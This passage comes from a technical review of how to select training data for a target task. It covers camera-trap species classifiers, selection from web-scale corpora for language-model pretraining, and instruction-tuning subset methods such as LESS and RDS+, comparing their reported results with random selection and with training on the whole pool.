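By contrast, in all four iWildCam camera-trap deployments, a model trained on about 300 query images had the highest accuracy in the benchmark. The best model was a fully fine-tuned network in iWildCam 2 and a linear probe in the other three. Hulkund and colleagues say the larger pool is valuable because models trained on small query sets often perform poorly. That fits their fully fine-tuned models, but not their camera-trap probes.

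Full fine-tuning on so few images looks unreliable. GeoDE 1 and 2 have the same 40 classes and the same number of query images, yet the fully fine-tuned models scored 0.87 and 0.45. The probes scored 0.85 and 0.83, so the 0.45 probably reflects a training run that went wrong. Hulkund and colleagues set aside a tenth of each iWildCam query set for tuning, which is about 30 images, so a single image changes the validation accuracy by three points.

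Auto Arborist is a harder case, because the probes failed there too. The query set has 1,500 photographs, covering 30 to 175 genera depending on the city. In Surrey, full fine-tuning on the query set reached an accuracy of 0.16, while training on the 70,000 Surrey photographs in the pool reached 0.86. Local data clearly suited the task, but 1,500 labels were far too few.

### Why 300 images can beat 130,000

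A query-only model can predict only the classes in its query set. In iWildCam 2 it chooses among 15 classes, while the model trained on the whole pool chooses among 182. Jeon and colleagues measured the effect of narrowing the list of classes at ten camera traps. Without any local training, BioCLIP 2 averaged 37.8% when it chose among 1,096 classes and 82.5% when it chose only among the species expected at each camera.

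In iWildCam 2, though, the list of species present explains little, since dropping the absent species from the pool raised accuracy only from 0.34 to 0.35. The query set also has roughly the right class frequencies, and matching those raised accuracy to 0.49, which still leaves 29 points unexplained.

The rest most likely comes from the cameras themselves. Hulkund and colleagues split each query set off from the deployment's own evaluation images, so the query and test photographs almost certainly show the same backgrounds. The pool has no images from those nine cameras. No burst spans both sets, but a model can still learn that one clearing is mostly visited by one species. This helps the ecologist if she leaves her cameras where they are, but she can't count on it if she moves them.

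The guarantee of at least two query images per class probably had little effect on these scores. A species that makes up 0.1% of the test images can change overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The guarantee would matter more to someone looking for that species, because a random query set could easily contain no images of it.

### Training on both

An ecologist with a labeled query set would naturally train on it together with a selected subset, but Hulkund and colleagues report no model trained this way. If she adds 300 query images from her park to 5,000 selected ones, they make up only about 6% of the training set, so images from other locations dominate training unless she gives the park images more weight.

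*Few-Shot Recognition via Stage-Wise Retrieval-Augmented Finetuning* (2024) avoids choosing a weight by training in two stages. The first fine-tunes the image encoder of a vision-language model on a few labelled target examples mixed with retrieved images, so the retrieved images help shape the features. The second retrains only the classifier, on the target examples alone. Fine-tuning on the target examples alone beat earlier methods by about 3%, and the two-stage method beat the best earlier one by more than 6%, so the retrieved images seem to have added about another 3%. The paper's target examples were balanced across classes, which a random sample from a park would not be.

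### Models trained for one region

Recent field studies use many more labels than a query set contains, but they draw them from one region and test on other sites in that region. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune's openly released weights on 42,719 cropped images of animals in 28 British classes. The test set was 20,212 images from the citizen-science project MammalWeb, excluding every sequence that overlapped with the training archive. The comparison included the newest DeepFaune and SpeciesNet, Google's worldwide classifier with more than 2,000 labels.

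| Model | Correct, exact species required | Correct at DeepFaune's coarser labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on British images, from an older DeepFaune | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuned on British images, from the newest DeepFaune | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Newest DeepFaune, no further training | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% |

Regional training improved scores by about 30 points when the task required exact species. When "squirrel" counted as correct for either squirrel, the unmodified DeepFaune scored slightly higher than both British models. Its 0.8-point lead over the newer one was not significant when Fergus resampled the images by contributor, which roughly means by site. The British images taught the model which names to use, but there is no sign that they made it better at telling the animals apart.

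That may be why so few labels were enough. Fergus drew a tenth of the training images at random within each class, 4,270 in all or about 150 per class. Training on them took 22 minutes on one graphics processor and gave 88.7% at the coarser labels, against 87.9% for retraining on all the images. The sample probably still covered a wide range of sites, so the result doesn't show that 4,270 images from a handful of cameras would do as well.

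Accuracy at familiar cameras was a poor predictor of accuracy elsewhere. The model's macro F1 was about 99 on held-out images from its training archive and 85 on MammalWeb, even at the coarser labels. It separated red from grey squirrels almost perfectly in the archive but labelled all three of MammalWeb's red squirrel images as grey. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report a similarly high mean average precision of 0.984 for a British detector, but they note that the test images came from the same sites and cameras as the training images.

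A longer list of species also creates new errors. The first British model labelled 407 images of roe deer as fallow deer, a species that doesn't occur in the test set. An ecologist who knew that her site had no fallow deer could have ruled out these errors without retraining the model.

In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) trained a classifier for sub-Saharan Africa on 52,292 images of 33 kinds of animal. It identified the correct species in 90.1% of 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, which contributed no training data, compared with 53.0% for SpeciesNet. Much of the gap comes from SpeciesNet's rule for falling back on coarser labels. SpeciesNet gave a species name for only 57% of the images and a coarser label for most of the rest, but when it did name a species, it was right about 93% of the time.

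Regional data alone were not enough. Two detectors trained on the same regional collection to both find and name animals reached only about 55%, largely because they found no animal in about a quarter of the images. The successful system used regional data only to name the animals. To find them, it used MegaDetector, which other researchers had trained on millions of images from many projects.

Both regional training sets resemble an expert subset chosen by location, but neither study isolates the effect of that choice. The regional and general models also differ in architecture, label list and fallback rules, and Fergus did not train the same network on a worldwide pool for comparison. The results can help someone choose between available models, but they can't show that a targeted subset would beat the whole pool.

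### One camera over time

The ecologist's query set was collected in the past, but her model will classify future images. The distance from the query set to the test data, a term in the loss bound described under theory, can therefore grow after she finishes selecting training data.

Jeon and colleagues tested models at fixed sites by dividing each camera's images into intervals of about 30 days, training on all the labelled images up to one interval, and testing on the next. Their score averages accuracy across species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

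Ordinary fine-tuning made BioCLIP 2 worse at all 20 cameras in a sample, and average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. Change over time was only part of the problem, because when Jeon and colleagues trained on labels from a camera's entire history, including the months they tested on, the fine-tuned model was still worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras. They attribute this to the uneven mix of species. On average, the two most common species supplied about 4,500 of a camera's images, or 71%, and the two rarest supplied about 49.

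This need not contradict the iWildCam probes, because the two studies use different metrics. Suppose a camera photographs ten species, and two of them supply 71% of its images. A model that recognises only those two scores 71% on overall accuracy, which DataS³ uses, but 20% on accuracy averaged over species. Jeon and colleagues also compared local training with a much stronger model, which already had the local species list.

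Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA and using a "balanced softmax" loss together repaired most of the damage. During training, this loss multiplies the odds of each species by its number of training images, so the network doesn't have to learn a preference for common species. The multipliers are removed for prediction. With labels from the whole history of 20 cameras, either change alone changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, but both together raised it from 85.9% to 90.3%.

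With these changes, training on past labels and testing on the next interval gave an average of 82.2% on the first sample of 20 cameras, compared with 75.8% for BioCLIP 2 alone. The benefit depended on how well BioCLIP 2 already did. At the seven cameras where it scored below 70%, local training added between 6 and 27 points. Of the six where it scored above 84%, four lost up to seven points and two gained less than two points.

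Local training also reduced accuracy on rare species. When Jeon and colleagues added species with fewer than ten images in an interval to the test for ten cameras, BioCLIP 2's accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 73.1%, while the accuracy of the model trained on each camera's whole history dropped from 88.3% to 66.8%. Adding images of those species from other cameras is an obvious remedy, and targeted selection might help most here. But Jeon and colleagues trained only on each camera's own images, so they didn't test this.

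The mix of species at a camera can change quickly. Jeon and colleagues measure this by adding up the absolute changes in each species' share from one interval to the next. The average was 0.77 at one camera, so about 39% of the images would have to change species to match the next interval's mix. At another it was 0.12, or about 6%. A class-matched subset could go out of date within a month at the first camera but stay useful for much longer at the second.

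They also stopped training partway at eight cameras with more than a year of images, and tested each frozen model on later intervals. Models frozen after the first quarter of the intervals averaged 73.1%, below the 76.2% that BioCLIP 2 reached without local training. Freezing after half gave 77.8%, and after three-quarters 82.7%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because models frozen later were tested on fewer intervals. Still, at these cameras a query set from the first few months would have been a poor sample of the rest.

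The latest images are not always the best guide to the next ones. At 50 cameras, Jeon and colleagues chose, for each coming interval, whichever past or current model did best on it. This raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.1%, close to the 87.0% of a model trained on the whole history. They used the future labels to choose, so some of the gain comes from hindsight. But seasons recur, and images from last year's wet season may represent the coming one better than last month's images do.

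Jeon and colleagues could not reliably tell from unlabelled images when a model needed updating. They tried two signals, the model's confidence on new images and the distance between their embeddings and those of earlier labelled images. On a set of intervals where updating helped in half the cases and hurt in the other half, decisions based on either signal were right only 47–48% of the time. Updating a model that should have been left alone lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3%, and failing to update one that needed it lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 64.6%. Fifty newly labelled images from separate triggers would be enough to reveal drops of this size, since they give a standard error of about six points at an accuracy of 80%.

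## Selecting from web-scale corpora for a target task

The ecologist can train on all 200,000 images in her pool, but someone who wants a small language model for science exams or medical text has too large a pool to use in full. RedPajama-V2, a collection of web text, holds 34.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model with 1.3 billion parameters might train on 120 billion of them, about 0.35%. The usual baseline is therefore one training pass over a random sample, and the fair test is whether a selected sample gives better results with the same compute. If it does, training on some text improves performance on the target task faster than training on other text. This doesn't show that the subset beats the whole pool, because a larger model with about 290 times the compute could train on all of it.

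The query set is easier to collect here. A language model learns to predict the next word, so plain text from the target already contains the labels.

### Comparing the scores of two language models

*Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Moore and Lewis, 2010) introduced an early method that researchers still use as a baseline. It trains one language model on the query set and another on a random sample of the pool, then compares their cross-entropy on each candidate sentence. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits per word needed to encode the sentence using a model's predictions. If $H_Q(s)$ is the cross-entropy of sentence $s$ under the query-set model and $H_T(s)$ is its cross-entropy under the pool model, the method keeps sentences for which $H_Q(s) - H_T(s)$ falls below a threshold. For example, a sentence about a European Commission proposal might take 6 bits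 per word under a model of parliamentary speech and 9 under a general model, for a score of −3, while "It was a long day" might take 5 under both and score 0. The method ranks the first sentence higher, even though the second has lower cross-entropy under the parliamentary model.

The score is the density ratio on a logarithmic scale, with the sign reversed and divided by the number of words $|s|$:

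$$H_Q(s) - H_T(s) = -\frac{1}{|s|}\log_2\frac{p_Q(s)}{p_T(s)}$$

Without the division by length, the score had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, and the method mostly picked very short sentences and did no better than random selection.

Moore and Lewis's pool was Gigaword, 3.4 billion tokens of news, and their query set was 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings. They could train on the whole pool because they used a 4-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous three. On later proceedings, the model trained on all of Gigaword had a perplexity of 135, meaning the next word was as uncertain as a choice among 135 equally likely words. Training on the best selected subset, less than 7% of the pool, lowered this to 101. Selecting text by the parliamentary model's scores alone lowered it only to 124. Random subsets always did worse than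 the whole pool.

Here a subset did beat all the data, but a 4-gram model resembles the fox average case. It adds up counts from every source, and its three words of context don't distinguish a news story from a debate. A large neural network can often make that distinction. Moore and Lewis also left out the query-only baseline, the perplexity of the parliamentary model itself.

### Matching words and topics

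Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, estimated the density ratio from word counts. Their method, DSIR, assigns every word and every pair of neighbouring words to one of 10,000 buckets. If bucket $j$ has a share $\gamma_Q(j)$ of the query set and $\gamma_T(j)$ of the pool, a text with $z_j$ entries in bucket $j$ gets the weight

$$w = \prod_j \left(\frac{\gamma_Q(j)}{\gamma_T(j)}\right)^{z_j}$$

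DSIR then draws texts at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Taking the texts with the highest weights instead would overshoot the target distribution. If the pool is 90% heads and 10% tails and the target is a fair coin, every tail has a higher weight than every head. The ten highest-weighted flips are then all tails, while a weighted draw of ten from a large pool gives about five of each.

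The pool was The Pile, a mixed collection of 1.6 billion short texts. For each of eight classification tasks, such as sorting news stories or film reviews, the researchers used the task's unlabelled training inputs as the query set and selected 25 million texts. They continued training RoBERTa, a 2019 model with about 125 million parameters, on these texts and then fine-tuned it on the task. The average F1 score was 83.8 with DSIR, 83.5 with collections that experts had assembled for each field, and 82.6 with random texts. On several tasks, scores varied between repeated runs by more than these differences.

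Selecting data for the wrong target hurt performance more than selecting for the right one helped. When Xie and colleagues tested models on tasks from a different field than the one the data was selected for, the average F1 was 81.2, lower than with random selection and even lower than RoBERTa with no extra training.

*Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) matches topics instead of words. Its method, CRISP, groups the texts of RedPajama-V2 into about 260,000 clusters by their embeddings and measures the fraction of query texts in each. During training, it picks clusters in those proportions and draws a random pool text from each cluster picked. This is the proportional rule described earlier for unlabelled queries, applied to trillions of tokens. It assumes that pool text and query text in the same cluster are interchangeable,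 which is more plausible when the clusters are small.

They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens each and tested them on multiple-choice questions. They used half of each question set to guide the selection and the other half for testing. ARC contains school science questions, in an easy and a hard version. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and RewardBench tests whether the model prefers the correct one of two solutions to a maths or programming problem.

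| Test | Random text | Moore and Lewis's score, with neural models | Cluster weights that align gradients | Classifier that separates query from pool text | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC easy | 58.4% | 58.9% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 71.2% |
| ARC hard | 27.4% | 30.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| MMLU | 30.0% | 31.1% | 31.0% | 32.4% | 33.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.1% | – | 67.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first three and 50% on the last, so these are weak models. Selection helped them much more on school science than on MMLU. On ARC, the 1.3-billion-parameter CRISP model beat a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on random text, using about a thirtieth of the training compute. Selection also made the models less general. A model trained for PubMed, a collection of medical papers, predicted 97% of held-out PubMed documents better than the random-text model did, but only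 6% of ordinary web documents.

### Predicting the loss from the training set

Matching methods assume that text resembling the target is useful for it. A datamodel tries to measure usefulness directly. In the original version, researchers train many models on different random subsets of the pool and record each model's loss on one query $q$. They then fit a regression that predicts the loss from which examples were in the subset $S$:

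$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_q(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \theta_{q,i}$$

The coefficient $\theta_{q,i}$ is the predicted change in the loss on query $q$ from including example $i$ in the training data. The selection method averages each example's coefficients over the query set and keeps the $B$ examples with the lowest averages.

Training enough models for such a regression is infeasible for a web corpus. *DsDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) instead approximated the coefficients from the gradients of four small trained models. These estimates are related to influence scores and share their tendency to favor duplicates.

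The pool was the English part of C4, a web crawl, split into 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens. For each of four tasks, the researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens selected from the pool. The query sets ranged from 660 algorithm puzzles to 23,107 SQuAD questions about Wikipedia passages. On every task, the model trained on selected data matched one trained on random text with ten times the compute.

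In a second test, they selected data for three of the tasks together and measured accuracy on 15 other benchmarks. On average, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the selected data matched one trained on random data with twice the compute. The gains were largest on benchmarks that resembled the three targets. Accuracy on NewsQA, another reading test, rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of plausible sentence endings, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%.

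### Looking alike and being useful

Engstrom and colleagues ran two similarity methods, DSIR and a classifier that separates query text from pool text, on the same four tasks. Neither consistently beat random selection. For SQuAD, the classifier chose encyclopedic passages that look like SQuAD's Wikipedia extracts, such as one about the medieval churches of Chernigov. The datamodels chose a sofa advertisement containing a question addressed to the reader. The datamodels also ranked some question-and-answer text among the worst in the pool, and a model trained on their lowest-ranked texts did worse than one trained on random text. Engstrom and colleagues compare such text to mislabelled examples, which a similarity score can't detect.

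Similarity does work in other experiments, including those of Grangier and colleagues. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested it at the largest scale, with more than 500 models. Its method, BETR, embeds over 14,000 benchmark questions and 10 million web documents and ranks the documents by closeness to each question. A document's score is the best rank any question gives it. A fast classifier learns to predict these scores for the rest of the 24-trillion-token pool, and the model trains on the top 10%. To reach the same accuracy across the ten target benchmarks, models trained this way needed about a fifth of the compute required with unfiltered text and 55% of the compute required with a strong general-purpose quality filter.

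BETR's results suggest two reasons why selecting by similarity sometimes fails. One is that average similarity can hide what individual queries need. Rewarding closeness to any one question gave an average accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 58.2% for rewarding average closeness to all of them. The other is that similarity to a respectable source is a poor target. Documents that resembled GitHub or arXiv gave lower accuracy than unfiltered text, and documents that resembled Wikipedia gave about the same. Neither reason explains the failures on SQuAD, where the similarity methods had the right target. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that word counts miss how instructions define a task. Their models were also much smaller than BETR's, which had up to 7 billion parameters in the main comparisons.

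In vision, *DataComp* (2023) tested web-data filters that targeted ImageNet, including the cluster filter that Hulkund and colleagues later adapted. The pool had 12.8 billion captioned images, and every entrant used the same training code, so only the data differed. A CLIP model trained on the best baseline dataset reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using its labels, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's CLIP trained with the same procedure and compute. Both models were trained on filtered web data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting ImageNet.

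### As compute grows

Grangier and colleagues also cut the pool to 120 billion tokens, so that the baseline model, which trained on random text, saw all of it once. CRISP trained on only about 5 billion distinct tokens, repeated 22.5 times on average. Its advantage on MMLU disappeared about a quarter of the way through training. When training is long enough to cover the whole pool, selecting a narrow subset mostly adds repetition.

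The best share of the pool to keep also grows with the training budget, even before the text runs out. In the BETR experiments, it was the top 3% at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and the top 30% at $10^{23}$. The 30% figure is probably extrapolated from fitted curves, since the researchers trained no model with a budget that large. Small models seem to benefit from narrowly selected data because they can't learn much else.

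### General text first, then specialised text

A model can also be trained on general text first and selected text afterwards. When Grangier and colleagues used CRISP for only the last tenth of training, accuracy on MMLU was 32.9%, compared with 33.4% when they used it throughout. One general model can therefore serve many targets, with only the last tenth of training repeated for each. Fine-tuning the general model on the query questions alone gave 31.0%.

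Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, asked how long the general phase should last. They clustered a web corpus into 16 domains, trained one model on everything, copied it 16 times and continued each copy on one domain. To predict the loss, they extended the usual scaling laws with a term for what general training leaves behind:

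$$E_\Delta = \frac{E_p}{\left[1+(D'/D_s)^{b}\right]\left[1+(N/N_s)^{a}\right]}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D'$ is the number of specialised tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. When $D' = 0$, this loss remains however much general text the model is trained on, but it shrinks as the model gets larger. It quantifies the effect of having too little capacity to fit the deployment and everything else at once.

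For models with 1.3 billion parameters and a total budget of 720 billion tokens, the best plan used 340 billion on the general phase. The specialised models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than a single general model on question answering and had 9% lower perplexity on five specialised collections. Each was trained on only about 364 billion tokens, half as many as the general model. Specialising from the first step did much worse than general training.

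Seto and colleagues had to share the budget among 16 domains. They say that with a single target, one should train on that target's data until it runs out. The ecologist is in that position because her network has already had its general training.

### The size of the query set

Selection helps most when target text is scarce. Grangier and colleagues used 14 million tokens of PubMed to guide selection, then finished training on varying amounts of PubMed, keeping total compute the same in every run. The table gives perplexity on held-out PubMed text.

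| PubMed tokens available for training | PubMed only | Random web text, then PubMed | CRISP, then PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 25.73 | 6.34 | 5.11 |
| 100 million | 10.09 | 5.98 | 5.00 |
| 500 million | 6.64 | 5.38 | 4.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 5.08 | 4.79 | 4.63 |
| 7.5 billion | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.44 |
| 26.7 billion | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 |

With 14 million tokens, the query-only model is useless and selected web text works clearly better than random web text. With 7.5 billion tokens, all three approaches perform nearly equally, and the best run in the last row used no web text. Similarly, intensive care units with plenty of data from their own patients gained nothing from outside data.

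The query set also has to be large enough to estimate cluster frequencies accurately. When Grangier and colleagues shrank the MMLU query set, accuracy fell, which they attribute to errors in these estimates. Finer clusters need more queries for the same reason. Going from 260,000 clusters to 16.7 million lowered accuracy on easy ARC questions from 71.2% to 62.3%, and on MMLU the model began to predict the query questions better than the test questions. But a few hundred examples can be enough for a narrow task, since CRISP gained eight points on RewardBench with 736 query questions.

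Variety also matters when a deployment includes many kinds of task. In the BETR experiments, targeting one to five benchmarks made little difference to accuracy on other tests, but accuracy then rose steadily as the researchers added more benchmarks, up to 39.

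## Comparisons in instruction tuning of language models

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model on requests paired with good answers. Many pools of such pairs are small enough to train on in full, so researchers can compare training on a selected subset with training on the whole pool, which they can't do for a web crawl. The query set is a handful of examples of the target task with answers, such as nine questions for TydiQA, a reading test in several languages, or eight for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The same examples usually appear in the prompt when researchers test the model.

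### Beating the whole pool with 5% of it

Xia and colleagues (2024) claimed that training on the 5% of a pool selected by LESS often beats training on all of it. They tested this with three models on MMLU (exam questions), TydiQA and BBH (hard reasoning puzzles). The pool combined four collections and had no obvious examples of the target tasks. Their appendix adds two baselines that many later studies omit: the untuned model and a model trained only on the query set.

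| Model and test | Untuned | Query set only | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, TydiQA | 46.4 | 52.8 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, BBH | 38.3 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, TydiQA | 53.1 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, BBH | 46.2 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
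| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B, TydiQA | 49.6 | 45.4 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B, BBH | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine rows, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five. For Llama 2 13B, the gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 points between LESS and the whole pool are too small to show which is better.

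On MMLU, Llama 2 13B and Mistral both scored highest with no instruction tuning. Training Mistral on the whole pool lowered its MMLU score by two points, and LESS beat the whole pool there only because it lowered the score by less. LESS beat all four alternatives in four rows, the three for TydiQA and the one for Mistral on BBH. The untuned model is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because its prompt includes the worked examples.

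Training on the query set alone did worse than LESS in eight of the nine rows and usually worse than no training. The query sets had between nine and 285 examples, and Xia and colleagues chose when to stop training by testing on the same examples. On the camera traps in DataS³, by contrast, a model trained on about 300 query images beat every subset.

The methods also selected different kinds of examples. For a Bengali question about a passage, word matching and hidden-state similarity picked Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English example that also required finding an answer in a given text. The quality of LESS's selection depended heavily on the warm-up run before scoring. With gradients from the untuned Llama 2 7B, the selected data gave an average score of 46.2, hardly better than 46.0 for random data, but with the warm-up the average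 was 49.3.

### Hidden states and millions of examples

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. Xia and colleagues compared examples by the hidden state of their last token, but on Llama 2 7B this did worse than random selection on all three tests. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got much better results with a variant called RDS+. It averages the hidden states of all the tokens in each example, weighting token $i$ in proportion to $i$ because later states reflect more of the text, and compares these averages by cosine similarity.

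Their pool was the 5.8 million examples considered for training Tülu 2, an openly documented instruction-tuned model, and 71% of them came from one source. For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 examples, either from the full pool or from a sample of 200,000, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. The table gives average scores across the tasks.

| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
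|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, with equal shares for each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Sentence embeddings (NV-Embed-v2) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Sentence embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run, too expensive |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ gained four points from the larger pool. On GSM8K alone, its score rose from 20.9 to 33.9. Of the eight methods that Ivison and colleagues ran on both pools, only RDS+ and the GTR embeddings did better with the larger one. The other four scoring methods did worse, perhaps because a larger pool contains more bad examples that a poor scoring method can rank highly. Both kinds of random selection also did slightly worse.

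Most of RDS+'s average lead over LESS on the smaller pool came from a test of writing Python functions, which has only 148 problems. RDS+ scored 31.8 on this test and LESS scored 19.6, which was worse than random selection. On the other six tasks, RDS+ averaged 48.9 and LESS averaged 48.4, and LESS was five points ahead on TydiQA.

When Ivison and colleagues compared only the requests, leaving out the query answers, the average for RDS+ fell from 46.4 to 43.2, one point above the better random baseline. Comparing only the answers gave 45.1, even though some answers were just the letter of a multiple-choice option. An answer shows whether the task calls for a letter, a number or a chain of reasoning, and the hidden states may capture this.

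They also selected a single training set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks together. Training on it gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 50.8 for the whole pool, 49.5 for Tülu 2's hand-built mixture, and 44.5 for a random subset. A random subset drawn equally from every source scored 47.5, which is nearly half of the gain from selection, without using a query set. By their formulas, scoring the pool and training on the 326,000 examples took about 40% of the compute needed to train on everything. RDS+ beat the whole pool only when it selected more than a million examples.

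The savings are smaller relative to random selection. Scoring 5.8 million examples takes about 190 times as much compute as training on 10,000 of them, so with a small budget someone could train on a far larger random subset instead. Ivison and colleagues found that selection became worth the extra compute at around 326,000 examples.

They also tested whether a general query set could replace one from the target task. Queries from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests, gave an average of 50.4 on the Tülu 2 pool, almost as good as queries from the tests. But with the newer Tülu 3 pool and Llama 3.1 8B, the same queries gave 67.3, seven points below random selection, while queries from the tests gave 76.1. This second result makes it risky to rely on general queries, although they highlight the first as evidence that queries needn't come from the target tasks.

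It is unclear why hidden states did so well here after failing for Xia and colleagues. The averaging explains only part of the difference, since using the last token alone still gave 45.4 on the smaller pool, above LESS. The two studies also used different pools, training recipes, and rules for turning similarity scores into a subset.

### Turning scores into a subset

Nayak and colleagues study the representation of the examples separately from the picking rule, which decides what to keep once every pool example has a similarity to every query. Suppose there are two queries, a maths problem and a Python exercise, and five pool examples with these similarities:

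| Pool example | Similarity to maths query | Similarity to Python query |
|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Maths 2, nearly a copy of Maths 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Mixed, a maths problem solved in code | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Code 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Code 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The "doubly greedy" rule from LESS scores each example by its highest similarity to any query and keeps the highest-scoring examples. With a budget of two, it keeps Maths 1 and Maths 2 and selects no example for the Python query.

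Round-robin selection, which Ivison and colleagues used, goes through the queries in turn, each time moving the closest remaining example from the pool to the training set. It selects Maths 1 for the maths query, Code 1 for the Python query, then Maths 2 for the maths query, and so on until the budget runs out. Every query gets the same number of examples, even an unusual one. When the query set is small, the method soon has to select examples that are far from each query. With GSM8K's eight queries and a budget of 10,000, it selects 1,250 examples per query.

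Nearest-neighbour rules divide one vote per query among its $K$ closest examples, and keep the examples with the most votes. KNN-Uniform divides the vote equally, so with $K = 3$ each neighbour gets a third. Mixed is a neighbour of both queries, so it gets two-thirds of a vote and comes first, while the other four examples tie. KNN-KDE reduces the votes for examples in crowded parts of the pool. If Maths 1 and Maths 2 each count half because they are nearly copies, they get a quarter of a vote each, less than the third that Code 1 and Code 2 each get.

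The last rule uses optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance. Each query starts with an equal pile of sand, and the rule finds the cheapest way to move the sand to the pool examples, where moving it from query $i$ to example $j$ costs $c_{ij} = (1 - s_{ij})/2$ for a cosine similarity $s_{ij}$. Ordinary optimal transport would fix how much sand every example must receive. If all examples had to receive the same amount, the plan would select nothing in particular. Nayak and colleagues therefore propose an unbalanced version, which replaces the fixed amounts with penalties:

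$$\min_{\pi \ge 0} \; \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,\pi_{ij} \;-\; \varepsilon H(\pi) \;+\; \tau_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \mathbf{1} \,\|\, \mu) \;+\; \tau_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\top \mathbf{1} \,\|\, \nu)$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the sand moved from query $i$ to example $j$, and the entropy $H$ rewards spreading it out. The last two terms penalise differences between the amounts the queries send, $\pi\mathbf{1}$, and a fixed target $\mu$, and between the amounts the examples receive, $\pi^\top\mathbf{1}$, and a fixed target $\nu$. The method keeps the examples that receive the most sand.

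Their settings are $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\tau_1 = \infty$ and $\tau_2 = 0.0001$, so every query must send all of its sand and the penalty on what the examples receive is almost zero. The solution is then close to a simple formula for the amount that example $j$ receives from $M$ queries:

$$r_j \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{e^{50\, s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{50\, s_{ik}}}$$

This is another form of voting, in which a query's vote for an example grows 2.7-fold with every extra 0.02 of similarity. In the example, Code 1 receives 0.46, Maths 1 receives 0.37, Maths 2 receives 0.13 and Mixed almost nothing. Nayak and colleagues say the unbalanced version can ignore outliers, but with these settings it can ignore only pool examples, because even an unusual query distributes its full share.

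### The controlled comparison

Nayak and colleagues combined these rules with three representations of the data, namely LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states and GTR sentence embeddings. Their main pool was about 198,000 examples sampled from the Tülu 2 data, and their main model was Llama 2 7B. The five target tasks were BBH, GSM8K, TydiQA, the Python functions and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with query sets of 8 to 81 examples. They used budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000, trained three models for each setting, and compared the selected subsets with random ones of the same size. They included the untuned model but no model trained on the whole pool, so we can't tell from the study whether any subset beats using all the data.

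They first tested whether subsets closer to the queries are better. For each representation, they ordered the pool by round-robin, split it into ten bands from closest to farthest, and trained a model on 500 examples from each band. With LESS gradients, the loss on the query set rose steadily with distance on every task. With hidden states and sentence embeddings, the loss showed little or no pattern, and on some tasks the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

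LESS succeeds here partly because its scores estimate how much an example will lower the loss on the queries, and the researchers measured the loss on those same queries. Selection by hidden states or embeddings doesn't use such an estimate. The result confirms that the approximations in LESS work, which wasn't obvious, but it doesn't show that a lower loss on eight maths problems makes a model better at maths.

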